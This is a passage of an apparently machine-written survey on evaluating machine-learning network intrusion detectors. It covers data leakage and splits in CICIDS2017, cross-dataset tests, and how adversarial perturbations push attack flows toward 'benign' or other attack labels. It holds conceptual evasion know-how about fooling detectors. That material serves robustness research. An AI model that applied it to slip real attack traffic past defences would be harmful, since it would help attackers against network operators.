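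Near-copies can still leak between training and test data after these fields are removed. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) dropped the identifying fields from the 2022 release and found that 384,746 of about 2.1 million flows, or 18%, were exact duplicates of others. Only 7,695 distinct port-scan flows remained. Some of this duplication is expected, because refused probes look much alike without the port number. Other duplicates are accidental. In *CNS2022 Code*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) tell users of the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, to delete a copied capture file that repeats the previous day's traffic.

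A random split can put copies of the same flow in both the training and test sets, so part of the test measures memorization. Oversampling before the split makes this worse. McCarthy and colleagues resampled every class to 300 flows and then set aside 30% for testing, so the same dozen SQL-injection flows supplied both the training and the test examples. Their network had an F1 of 1.00 on that class. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest on the corrected data without such resampling, and it had an F1 of 0.00 because it labelled all three SQL-injection flows in the test set benign. The models also differ, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

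Data preparation can also cause leakage. *ST-GAT* (2026) warns against fitting the rescaling or choosing features before splitting the dataset, and against cutting a sequence of flows into overlapping windows, which can put the same flow in both the training and test sets. For a rare class, a few shared flows are enough to change the measured recall.

*Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (2026) tests two of several alternatives to the random split on CICIDS2017. The first trains on the earliest 80% of the traffic and tests on the rest. Because each attack has its own time slot in the week of traffic, this puts all the Friday-afternoon port scans and distributed floods in the test set, and a multi-class model cannot predict classes missing from its training data. The second keeps all flows with the same addresses, ports and protocol in the same set. But an attack tool can open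 thousands of almost identical connections from different source ports, and these can still end up in both the training and test sets.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps each capture file whole when splitting data into training and test sets. With identifying fields removed, a LightGBM model detected 79.7% of attacks under this split and 93.7% under a random one. Macro-averaged F1 was about 88% in both cases, so reporting only F1 would have hidden the difference.

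Zaro shows that the choice of split also affects robustness scores. He trained two-label detectors on de-duplicated data, perturbed attack flows within a fixed budget, and measured the share still detected under the strongest attack. He then replaced the random split with a chronological one, training on the earliest 70% of each attack family and testing on the latest 30%. A convolutional neural network's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 96.2% on unperturbed attacks and from 90.9% to 80.3% on perturbed ones. The random split therefore overstated robustness more than ordinary accuracy. The tree-based models lost less than two points under perturbation.

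### Holding out whole attack campaigns

João Campos applied a stricter test in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. He first reproduced the near-perfect results of earlier work. With a random 70/30 split of CICIDS2017, a random forest had an F1 of 0.997 with binary labels and 0.998 with multi-class labels. He then trained on all but one attack campaign and tested on the one left out. Where a dataset did not identify campaigns, he approximated them by day.

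This method needs at least two campaigns per class, but most classes in CICIDS2017 have only one. Campos therefore merged the denial-of-service tools into one class, the two Patator attacks into another, and port scans with infiltration. He left out classes he could not sensibly merge. The table gives the best F1 for each dataset among random forests and boosted trees of several depths.

| Dataset | Two labels | Many labels |
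|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, original | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CICIDS2017, 2022 corrections | 0.949 | 0.896 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.767 | 0.288 |

Campos blames leakage in the random split for the drop from 0.997 to 0.596. Leakage probably explains much of the drop, but the strict test is also harder. With Hulk left out, for example, the model has to recognise a denial-of-service tool it has never seen. Campos acknowledges this and calls the test conservative.

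The merged classes also cause difficulties. On the original data, the multi-class model recognised none of the "Infiltration" flows. That class combined 36 flows from Thursday's break-in with almost 159,000 from Friday's port scan, so with Friday left out, the model had only the 36 break-in flows to learn from. The corrections removed errors, but they also changed the examples available for training. In the corrected data, the merged class has about 231,000 flows from three campaigns, and the model classified most of them correctly.

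On UNSW-NB15, a random forest's balanced accuracy (the average recall over classes) was 99.3% with two labels and 38.2% with ten. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would score 50% and 10% respectively. With ten labels, the model misclassified many "Analysis", "DoS" and "Shellcode" flows as "Exploits", which Campos attributes to uneven class sizes. Overlapping labels may also contribute, since a denial-of-service attack that exploits a software flaw fits both "DoS" and "Exploits".

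He also trained separate detectors for individual attacks. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, this raised recall for distributed floods from 0.2% to 68.4%, although only half the alerts were correct. The flood traffic was evidently detectable, and the multi-class model had been mislabeling it.

### Moving to another network

In 2024, Husák and colleagues wrote that most researchers assumed a model trained on one dataset would fail on another, but that hardly anyone had tested this. Several teams have now tested it. Campos trained models on CICIDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has the same features and similar attacks. With two labels, a random forest detected 68% of attacks and boosted trees detected 24%. With many labels, balanced accuracy was between 14% and 17%. When the datasets were swapped, a multi-class model had an F1 of 0.81 but a balanced accuracy of 29%, which suggests that it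 did well on the common classes and badly on the rest.

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) reviews similar results, including one study in which near-perfect models fell to chance level on other datasets and another that found losses of up to 30 points in macro-averaged F1. Some of the loss comes from how the tests are set up. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest's performance dropped sharply between UNSW-NB15 and another dataset, TON_IoT, but the two share only seven features, so the model also had less information than in the tests within one dataset.

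Zaro kept the network the same and changed only the attacks. He removed one attack family at a time from the training data and measured how much of that family each detector still flagged, with the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of benign flows.

| Model | Perturbed known attacks detected | Unseen attack families detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
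| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network for tabular data) | 94.6% | 22.8% |

A high robustness score thus applies only to the attacks in the training set. Results for unseen families also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random samples and starting weights. The FT-Transformer flagged 88% of unseen bot traffic in one run and none in the other four.

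### Generating traffic on demand

Because many of these problems come from fixed datasets, some researchers prefer to generate attack traffic as they need it. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge et al., 2025) presents an open-source tool that runs an attacker and one or more targets in isolated containers, which are lightweight simulated machines. A short configuration file sets the attack command, the network's speed, delay and packet loss, and the label for the resulting flows. In one example, the scanning program nmap probes a web server for 30 seconds, and the flows are labeled "port-scan". Other researchers can repeat the experiment from the same file.

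Verkerken and colleagues compared ten network activities in ConCap with the same activities on a real network and found negligible differences. They also report that, for training and testing classifiers, ConCap's flows are equivalent to those from benchmark datasets and a real smart home. A researcher could use ConCap to run Heartbleed a hundred times with different settings, which would produce varied examples for training and separate campaigns to hold out for testing.

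ConCap is intended mainly for malicious traffic, so the benign flows must come from another source. If the two sources differ incidentally, such as in typical network delay, a classifier could learn that difference as a shortcut. ConCap also labels captured flows as the configuration file specifies, because the attacker container only runs attacks. A connection that fails before sending any data could therefore still be labelled as that attack, which is how the mislabelled bot and XSS flows got into CICIDS2017.

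## How a perturbation changes the predicted class

A perturbation changes the label of a correctly classified flow only when it makes another class's score higher than the true class's score. Which class's score exceeds the true class's first depends on the initial difference between the two scores and how quickly the perturbation reduces it.

### The distance to each rival class

In a linear model, class $c$ has the score $z_c = w_c \cdot x + b_c$, where $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant called the bias. The true class $y$ leads a rival $k$ by $z_y - z_k$, and a perturbation $\delta$ changes that lead by $(w_y - w_k) \cdot \delta$. If no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$, the lead can shrink by at most $\epsilon \|w_y - w_k\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The rival draws level at the budget

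$$\epsilon_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|w_y - w_k\|_1}.$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula to find the nearest rival class. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves that no smaller perturbation can change a linear model's predicted class.

A hypothetical classifier uses two features to label each network flow as Benign or as traffic from one of two web-flooding tools, Hulk and GoldenEye. The features are standardised, so they can be negative or greater than 1. One Hulk flow has the feature values (1.5, 0).

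| Label | Weights | Bias | Score | Budget needed to draw level with Hulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hulk | (2, 0) | 1 | 4.0 | |
| GoldenEye | (1, 1) | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.6 / 2 = 0.30 |
| Benign | (0, −2) | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 / 4 = 0.75 |

A budget just above 0.30 is enough to change the label to GoldenEye, and one just above 0.75 is enough to change it to Benign. At a budget of 0.5, an untargeted test would count this flow as a failure, although every perturbed version still triggers a web flood alert.

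For a targeted attack, $\epsilon_k$ is only a lower bound on the required budget, because the target class must score higher than all the other classes, not only the true one. Here Benign must also score higher than GoldenEye, which takes a budget of 0.6. The same perturbation closes both gaps, so the required budget is still 0.75.

### Why an untargeted attack may miss "benign"

FGSM moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, the gradient of a linear model is

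$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k w_k - w_y = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k (w_k - w_y).$$

The second form shows that the gradient combines the directions towards all the other classes, weighting each by that class's current probability. The probabilities here are 0.63 for Hulk, 0.34 for GoldenEye and 0.03 for Benign, so the direction towards GoldenEye gets 11 times as much weight as the one towards Benign. The gradient is (−0.41, 0.28), and FGSM follows its signs, (−, +). It lowers the first feature, which reduces Hulk's score, and raises the second, which increases GoldenEye's score and reduces Benign's.

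With a budget of 0.8, Benign is within reach, but untargeted FGSM goes the other way.

| Label | Original score | After untargeted FGSM | After FGSM targeted at Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulk | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| GoldenEye | 3.4 | **3.4** | 1.8 |
| Benign | 1.0 | −0.6 | **2.6** |

A larger budget would not help, because a longer untargeted FGSM step lowers Benign's score further. PGD with random starting points does slightly better, reaching Benign from about one start in seven at a budget of 0.8 and GoldenEye from the rest. But the loss is higher at the GoldenEye end point (1.33, against 1.02 at the Benign one), so a program that keeps only the highest-loss result would still report GoldenEye. A study that runs an untargeted attack and counts the "benign" labels can therefore underestimate evasion, even with a strong attack.

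### Networks with curved boundaries

The same calculation works locally for neural networks, even though they are not linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation at the current point, step to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeat until the predicted class changes. On image networks, their perturbations were typically at most about a fifth as long as FGSM's. The method is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so the length of the one it finds is an upper limit on the true distance to the boundary.

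Hein and Andriushchenko give a lower limit on the distance to a label change. They replace $\|w_y - w_k\|_1$ with the largest possible difference between the gradients of the two class scores within a chosen radius of the input. The label cannot change within the resulting distance or the chosen radius, whichever is smaller. The true distance lies between this lower limit and the upper limit, and the gap can be wide.

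A flexible network may also assign small regions close to ordinary flows to the wrong class. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell noisy copies of a handwritten 0 from noisy copies of a 1, after deliberately mislabelling some of the training images. Most of the adversarial examples they found lay near mislabelled images. On the full set of digits, error under attack rose much faster than ordinary test error as the share of wrong labels increased. This suggests that the attack flows labelled benign in the original CICIDS2017 could harm robustness more than accuracy if the network is flexible enough to memorise them.

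### Evasion, cross-attack confusion and total error

Each perturbed malicious flow keeps its correct label, becomes "benign" or receives the wrong attack name. Over malicious flows, then,

$$1 - \text{robust accuracy} = \text{evasion rate} + \text{cross-attack confusion rate}.$$

In the earlier 1,000-flow example, the classifier mislabels 22 of the 100 malicious flows, an error of 0.22. Evasion accounts for 0.10 of this and cross-attack confusion for 0.12. Robust accuracy would be 0.78 whether all 22 errors were evasions or none were.

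The equation holds for one set of perturbed flows, but not for worst cases measured separately, because an attacker may be able to cause either kind of error on the same flow. At a budget of 0.8, the Hulk flow above counts towards both worst-case evasion and worst-case confusion, but only once towards worst-case error.

There is still a fixed order between worst-case error and worst-case evasion. For a malicious flow $x$ with true label $y$, let $S$ be the set of allowed perturbations, and define

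- $U(x) = 1$ if some $\delta$ in $S$ gives $f(x + \delta) \neq y$, and 0 otherwise;
- $E(x) = 1$ if some $\delta$ in $S$ gives $f(x + \delta) = \text{benign}$, and 0 otherwise.

Because $y$ is an attack type, any perturbation that produces "benign" also produces a wrong label. So $E(x) \leq U(x)$ for every malicious flow, and averaging over the flows gives

$$\text{worst-case evasion rate} \leq \text{worst-case untargeted error}.$$

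The proof makes no assumption about the type of model, so it covers decision trees as well as neural networks. It does require both scoring methods to use the same model, flows and allowed perturbations. Under those conditions, collapsed scoring cannot make a multi-class model look less robust to worst-case perturbations of malicious flows.

### Why the inequality does not rank two separate models

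A two-label model trained on the same traffic has its own boundary, so the inequality does not apply to it. Suppose two such models both classify the unperturbed Hulk flow correctly. In the first, the malicious score minus the benign score is $4x_1 - 4$, where $x_1$ is the first feature. This difference is 2 at the Hulk flow, and an attacker can reduce it to zero with a budget of 0.5. In the second, the difference is $2x_1$, and the model would withstand any budget below 1.5.

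Whether the two-label or the three-label model is more robust depends on whether a test counts every wrong label or only missed attacks. The two-label model labels the attack flow benign at a budget of 0.5. The three-label model gives its first wrong label at 0.30 but does not label the flow benign until 0.75. An untargeted test would therefore rank the two-label model as more robust, while a test that counts only missed attacks would favor the three-label model.

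### How weak attacks break the order

Experiments measure only the errors that a particular attack causes, which may be fewer than in the worst case. If the untargeted attack is weaker than the targeted one, the measured evasion rate can exceed the measured untargeted error.

This can happen even in a linear model with one feature. Let the flow sit at 0, with these scores:

- Hulk scores 4, with a weight of 0.
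- GoldenEye scores 3, with a weight of −1.
- Benign scores 2.2, with a weight of 2.

Benign's score equals the true class's score at a distance of 0.9, and GoldenEye's does at a distance of 1. The gradient still points towards GoldenEye, because GoldenEye's probability is more than twice Benign's. With a budget of 0.95, untargeted FGSM raises GoldenEye's score to 3.95, which is too low to change the predicted class. FGSM targeted at Benign moves the flow in the opposite direction and raises Benign's score to 4.1, so the classifier predicts Benign. If this flow were the whole test set, the evasion rate would be 100% under the targeted attack and the error rate would be 0% under the untargeted attack.

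In image experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that FGSM could leave some inputs correctly classified on some datasets even at very large budgets. One remedy is to run both untargeted and targeted attacks on every flow and count an untargeted success whenever any of them produces a wrong label. The measured untargeted rate then cannot be lower than the targeted rate, as long as both use the same flows. Excluding already misclassified flows from only one rate could reverse this order.

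### Trees and split thresholds

A decision tree's output can change only when a feature value crosses a split threshold, so the size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how close the flow is to those thresholds.

Suppose a forest of three trees votes on a flow with a rescaled packet rate of 0.52. The first tree votes Hulk if the rate is at least 0.50 and GoldenEye otherwise. The second uses the same rule with a threshold of 0.51. The third votes Hulk if the rate is at least 0.20 and Benign otherwise. All three vote Hulk. Reducing the rate by 0.03, to 0.49, changes the first two votes to GoldenEye, which becomes the predicted class. No change to the rate can give Benign a majority, because only the third tree can vote for it.

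Ordinary training usually doesn't account for how close a tree's thresholds are to the data. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) illustrates this with ten points and a split that classifies eight of them correctly. All ten are so close to the threshold that small perturbations reduce the accuracy to zero, while a split on the other feature remains more accurate under perturbation. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports a similar pattern in real models. On pairs of handwritten digits, ordinary boosted trees put almost all their thresholds very close to 0 or 1, whereas trees trained to withstand perturbations put most of them between 0.3 and 0.7.

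Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that a random forest's accuracy on ACI-IoT-2023 traffic fell from 99.98% to about 27% when each feature could change by up to 0.01 standard deviations. They generated the perturbed flows using a convolutional network, which itself kept an accuracy of 95.5%. They attribute the forest's drop to its thresholds, arguing that its discontinuous boundaries are easy to cross, while a neural network's smooth boundaries require larger changes.

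In Zaro's tests, the random forest withstood perturbation better than the convolutional network, so discontinuity alone cannot explain the result. The two studies used different data, attacks and scoring, and their choice of features may also matter. Unlike Zaro, Raj and colleagues kept the flow identifier, source port and timestamp. If the timestamp leaks the label, a tiny change to it could move a flow into another attack's time slot. Retraining their forest without these fields would test this explanation.

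A transfer attack also does not find the smallest perturbation that changes the forest's predicted label. Exact solvers can find it, but *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that the time they need grows exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with tree depth and the number of trees.

### A certificate based on thresholds

For one unusual kind of classifier, counting the nearby thresholds can prove that a label is safe. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, study models that store patterns in memory instead of learning weights. The standard version, WiSARD, works in three steps:

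1. It compares each feature with a list of thresholds and writes a 1 for each threshold the feature reaches. With thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a value of 0.7 becomes 1110.
2. It divides the resulting bits into groups called tuples. For each class, it has a record of the patterns each tuple showed in training.
3. It gives a class one point for each tuple whose current pattern is on that class's record. The class with the most points wins.

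A perturbation that crosses no threshold leaves every bit unchanged, so it cannot affect the label. Coutinho and colleagues define the threshold exposure of an input as the number of thresholds within $\epsilon$ of its features:

$$H_\epsilon(x) = \sum_j \sum_k \mathbf{1}\{|x_j - \tau_{j,k}| \leq \epsilon\},$$

where $\tau_{j,k}$ is threshold $k$ of feature $j$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At most $H_\epsilon(x)$ bits can change.

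Their example has two features, $x = (0.34, 0.74)$, the four thresholds above and a budget of 0.07. The first feature can range from 0.27 to 0.41, which includes only the threshold 0.4, and the second from 0.67 to 0.81, which includes only 0.8. The exposure is therefore 2. In the worst case, the code changes from 1000 1110 to 1100 1111.

Let $q$ be the number of tuples that contain at least one changeable bit, and let $\Delta$ be the winning class's lead over its nearest rival in points. Each of the $q$ tuples can cost the winner one point and give the rival one point, so the lead can shrink by at most $2q$. If

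$$\Delta > 2q,$$

no perturbation within the budget can change the label. In the example, if the two changeable bits belong to different tuples, then $q = 2$ and the winner needs a lead of at least 5 points. If they share a tuple, a lead of 3 is enough. A smaller lead does not mean that an attack exists, only that the certificate offers no guarantee.

The same counting works for a random forest in which each tree has one vote. In the three-tree forest, Hulk leads by three votes, but two trees can change ($q = 2$), so a lead of five would be needed to guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. A weaker condition is enough to rule out evasion alone. At least one attack class must lead Benign by more than $2q$ votes, even if the attack classes might overtake one another.

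The certificate covers only the standard WiSARD. Coutinho and colleagues have not yet extended it to versions that save memory by letting different patterns share storage. They used two attacks on handwritten digits to test how the number of thresholds affects the standard version. One attack searched directly for pixels to push across thresholds. The other used a multi-step variant of FGSM to generate perturbations on a neural network, then transferred them to WiSARD.

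| Thresholds per pixel | Direct search succeeded | Transfer succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 90.0% | 25.5% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 39.7% |

Accuracy on unperturbed digits stayed between 94.5% and 95.0% throughout, so the extra thresholds added considerable risk for little benefit. Even with one threshold per pixel, the model was not robust. It would have appeared robust if tested only with the transfer attack, although the two attacks measured their budgets differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

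The position of the thresholds mattered as well as their number. A related model places its thresholds where the training values are most common, and random changes of 0.1 per pixel cut its accuracy from 95.2% to 10.1%. With evenly spaced thresholds and no other change, its accuracy was 94.3% under the same noise. Classifiers that use flow records may have a similar weakness, because many flow features are often exactly zero and a small perturbation could push all of those zeros across a threshold just above zero. Coutinho and colleagues also ran tests on intrusion datasets, where they measured evasion separately from accuracy.

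### Do fewer classes make a classifier more robust?

The inequality above compares two ways of scoring one model, not models trained with different numbers of labels. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* that training with fewer labels produces a better boundary.

Researchers trained a series of networks to recognise one target class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simplest network had two labels, the target and "other", and each later network split one more class out of "other", up to the full ten. An error counted only if an attack moved an image into or out of the target class, so the extra labels did not make the test harder merely by adding more ways to be wrong. If "benign" were the target class, this would amount to collapsed scoring, which counts only confusions between benign and attack traffic.

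Robust accuracy fell as the number of labels rose. Reducing the labels from ten to six made little difference, but reducing them to four or two improved robust accuracy considerably. This result held on average over 20 random orderings of the classes. All the networks in this comparison were trained adversarially, on examples with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. On unperturbed images, networks with ordinary training did slightly better with more labels.

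Qian and colleagues combined ten two-label networks, one per class, into a ten-class classifier. For the larger networks, this usually raised robust accuracy under PGD by one to three percentage points over a single ten-class network. A two-level hierarchy of classifiers had poor robustness, so this improvement may not extend to two-stage intrusion detectors.

Other studies also link more classes to lower robustness, but most of their evidence is less directly relevant to evasion. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves a bound under which the probability of misclassification rises with the number of classes, assuming the classes are equally common, which they are not in intrusion data. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend on three image datasets with ordinary training. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*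 (2020) reports it on handwritten digits under FGSM, even with the total number of training images held constant. However, if any wrong label counts as an error, each new class gives an attacker another way to succeed, so robust accuracy can fall even if no class becomes easier to confuse with a particular target.

Comparisons between datasets provide even weaker evidence. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that one black-box attack needed more noise when there were fewer classes. However, two other attacks needed much larger perturbations on ImageNet, which usually has 1,000 classes, than on datasets with 10 or 100. Image size also differed between the datasets, so neither result isolates the effect of the number of classes.

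In *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2025) attacked two-label networks trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic and ten-label networks trained on handwritten digits. With one hidden layer and an FGSM budget of 0.1, accuracy was 93.9% on traffic and 35.3% on digits. They attribute much of this difference to the number of features, which was 78 for traffic and 784 for images. Accuracy also overstated how robust the traffic models were, since the deepest one was still 80% accurate at this budget but detected none of the attack traffic.

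### Evidence that more labels can help

Sanyal and colleagues found the opposite effect on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They trained one network on the 100 classes, adding up its scores within each group, and another directly on the 20 groups. Both used ordinary training. At every perturbation budget tested, the network trained on 100 classes made fewer errors under attack, even though only confusion between groups counted as an error.

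In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation. They study data made of $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions, with cluster centres at right angles to one another and $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. Some clusters are labelled positive and the rest negative. They prove that, under their assumptions, ordinary training with these two labels makes each neuron respond to the average of all the clusters in one class.

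An attacker can exploit that average. If the attacker takes an input at the centre of a positive cluster, subtracts $1/k$ of every positive centre and adds $1/k$ of every negative centre, the two class scores become equal. Because the centres are at right angles, the total change has length only $\sqrt{kd}/k = \sqrt{d/k}$. Every cluster contributes a little to the change in scores, including those unrelated to the input.

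If the network instead learns a separate label for each cluster, each neuron responds to one centre. Li and colleagues prove that the network then withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{k}$. In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on ten labels and evaluated on two also resisted PGD better than networks trained on two labels.

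The extra labels do not guarantee greater robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies every cluster almost perfectly but is as fragile as the two-label one. Whether the labels help depends on which of many possible solutions training finds. Even without an attacker, finer labels do not always help. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) found that they improved accuracy for small datasets and for larger networks, while coarse labels were better for large datasets and smaller networks.

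These findings may be compatible with those of Qian and colleagues, whose networks had undergone adversarial training, if fine labels help ordinary training by forcing a network to learn separate features. Adversarial training may already do this, in which case the extra labels would only add boundaries that a perturbation could cross. None of these studies tests that explanation directly. Qian and colleagues also grouped the classes differently, setting one against nine, while Li and colleagues set five against five.

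All of this evidence on training with more or fewer labels comes from images or artificial data, and attack types in network traffic may not form separate clusters. A flood and a password-guessing attempt probably differ in many features, so separate labels could help a classifier learn both. Hulk and GoldenEye are much more alike, and giving them separate labels may mostly add a boundary that small perturbations can cross.

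## Keeping the traffic valid and the attack working

The examples so far let a perturbation change each feature separately. An attacker on a network can only send packets, and the flow software calculates the features from them, so many features change together.

Suppose a flow has five packets, sent at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. It lasts 8 seconds, with a minimum gap between packets of 1 second, a mean gap of 2 and a maximum of 4. The rate is 0.625 packets per second. If the sender delays the last packet by two seconds, the duration becomes 10 seconds, the mean gap 2.5, the maximum gap 6 and the rate 0.5. The sender cannot make the same five packets span a longer time while shortening every gap. FGSM does not account for these links between features, so it may produce a feature vector that no sequence of packets could have.

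elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, call the features that change unintentionally "collateral damage". An attacker who delays one packet to alter the maximum gap also alters the duration and the rate, and those extra changes may push the flow back towards its correct class.

### Validity and coherence

In their 2023 work on connected devices, Vitorino and colleagues set two conditions for a realistic adversarial example. The first is validity: the features must be possible together, and the flow must be able to cross a network. If a perturbation raises the minimum time between packets above the maximum, a classifier might label the flow benign, but no such flow could occur in real traffic.

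The second condition is coherence, meaning that the flow still serves the purpose of its attack type. The paper's example is a short denial-of-service attack, which overloads a server with rapid requests and so has a very low minimum gap. A perturbation could raise that minimum while keeping it below the maximum. The flow would still be valid, but perhaps too slow to overload the server. It would then be harmless, and "benign" would be the correct label.

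One proposed coherence rule requires the minimum gap to stay at or below the highest value known for the short denial-of-service class. This is easy to check, but a value that has occurred before doesn't guarantee that the attack would work, because the recorded flows may include attacks that failed, as many did in CICIDS2017. The rule can also be too strict. An attacker might make up for slower flows by opening more of them, and a server could fail under thousands of flows that each break the rule. No test of a single flow can fully settle whether a flood does harm, because that depends on all its flows together.

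### The true label after a perturbation

The usual definition of robust accuracy compares the classifier's prediction with the flow's original label, which assumes that the perturbation has not changed the flow's true class. In binary classification, this assumption fails only if the attack stops working, but in multi-class classification it also fails if the perturbation turns one type of attack into another.

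If a perturbation makes a Hulk flow last long enough, for instance, the record may describe a connection that attacks through very slow requests, as slowloris does. "Slowloris" would then be a correct label, but a standard test would count it as an error and still accept "Hulk".

In a hypothetical example of the effect on the scores, a study perturbs 100 flood flows and then determines, by some method, what each has become.

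| Classifier's label | Flows | Still a flood | Now a slow attack | Now harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 60 | 52 | 0 | 8 |
| Slow attack | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Benign | 25 | 15 | 0 | 10 |

Robust accuracy is 0.60 and the evasion rate is 25% when scored against the original labels. Against the true labels, accuracy is 0.67, because 52 + 5 + 10 predictions are correct. Only 82 flows are still malicious, and the classifier labels 15 of those benign, so the evasion rate is 18%. The correction could instead have lowered accuracy if the classifier had still labelled most of the harmless flows "flood".

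Zaro mixed the features of flows from two attack families, taking between 30% and 70% from each. His detectors were binary, so he could label every mixture malicious. In a multi-class study, a flow that is half port scan and half flood would have no obvious label. Researchers could accept either family as correct or leave such flows out, but accepting only one would be arbitrary.

Some flows, such as refused connections, have no clear type even before perturbation. The altered record alone is not enough to determine which type such a flow should now have.

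A study could establish the true label by running the altered attack against a test machine and measuring what it achieves. The measure would have to suit the attack type:

- for a flood, how long ordinary users wait for a response;
- for a port scan, how many open ports it finds;
- for password guessing, how many attempts reach the login service.

The experimenters would set a minimum for each measure in advance. Traffic that fell below it would no longer count as that attack, and traffic that met another type's minimum could be relabelled as that type. Setting the minimums takes judgement, since people may disagree about whether a flood that doubles waiting times has succeeded. Reporting results for several values would help. This test needs real packets, so researchers who work only with flow records need a simpler substitute.

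### How A2PM sets its limits

In *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns*, Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça (2022) present A2PM, a method that learns from recorded flows what values each attack class can have. It then perturbs each flow only within the limits for its class.

The interval pattern handles numerical features. For each class, it records the lowest value $m$ and the highest value $M$ of every feature. It then changes a feature by

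$$P = (M - m)\, r,$$

where $r$ is a random number, normally between 0.1 and 0.3. It adds or subtracts $P$ at random and clips the result to the range from $m$ to $M$. If the mean gap in a class runs from 0 to 20 seconds, one change is between 2 and 6 seconds. The user can restrict features such as packet counts to whole-number changes.

The combination pattern handles categorical features such as protocol and connection flags. It records which values occur together in a class and replaces a flow's whole combination with another recorded one. The user can lock some features so that they don't change. On CICIDS2017, Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça locked the port and protocol so that a perturbed flow would still suit the service under attack.

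A2PM runs the perturbed flow through the classifier and repeats the process until the label changes as desired, for up to 50 rounds in these experiments. It needs the list of features and the classifier's predictions but not gradients, so it works on random forests as well as neural networks.

With fixed ranges, this procedure guarantees that every numerical value it changes stays within the range recorded for the class, and that every combination of categories it introduces has occurred in that class. JSMA guarantees neither. Given a slowloris flow, it produced a record with two destination ports, 80 and 88. It also added a flag that closes the connection, although slowloris depends on keeping connections open.

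A2PM does not guarantee that the numerical features are consistent with one another, because the interval pattern changes them separately. The same slowloris flow is an example. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published values above them.

| | Original flow | After A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 109.03 s | 119.05 s |
| Mean gap between packets | 13.60 s | 19.37 s |
| Packets per second | 0.0825 | 0.0429 |
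| Packets implied by the rate | 9.0 | 5.1 |
| Packets implied by the mean gap | 9.0 | 7.1 |

Both calculations give nine packets for the original values. For the perturbed values, one gives about five packets and the other gives seven, so no real flow could have all of these values. Vitorino and colleagues nevertheless judged this example valid and coherent. They picked it at random and examined only one flow from each of their two datasets, which is too few to show how often A2PM's output is realistic.

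The learned ranges don't determine a flow's true label either, because ranges for similar attacks overlap. A perturbed Hulk flow can stay within Hulk's limits and also fall within GoldenEye's. A single unusual or mislabelled flow can also widen the range for its whole class. These doubts apply to any comparison of two-label and many-label models that relies on A2PM.

Other methods keep the feature values consistent by recomputing some of them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups related features and recomputes those that depend on others. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) also recomputes derived features, but does not claim that a packet trace exists for every resulting vector.

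Zaro took a simpler approach in his main tests. He perturbed only the 42 features he considered under the attacker's control, clipped them to the range of the training data, rounded whole-number features and put each minimum, mean and maximum back in order. He left the server's side of the conversation unchanged, which can cause a mismatch because a server that receives requests more slowly will usually also reply more slowly.

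### Four levels of realism

elShehaby and Matrawy rank adversarial attacks on intrusion detectors by how practical they are.

| Level | What the attacker changes | What the change respects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Features | Nothing beyond the budget |
| 2 | Features | Links between features, and the limits of categorical and binary ones |
| 3 | Network traffic | The same limits, and the network's rules, but the attack may no longer work |
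| 4 | Network traffic | All of these, and the attack still works |

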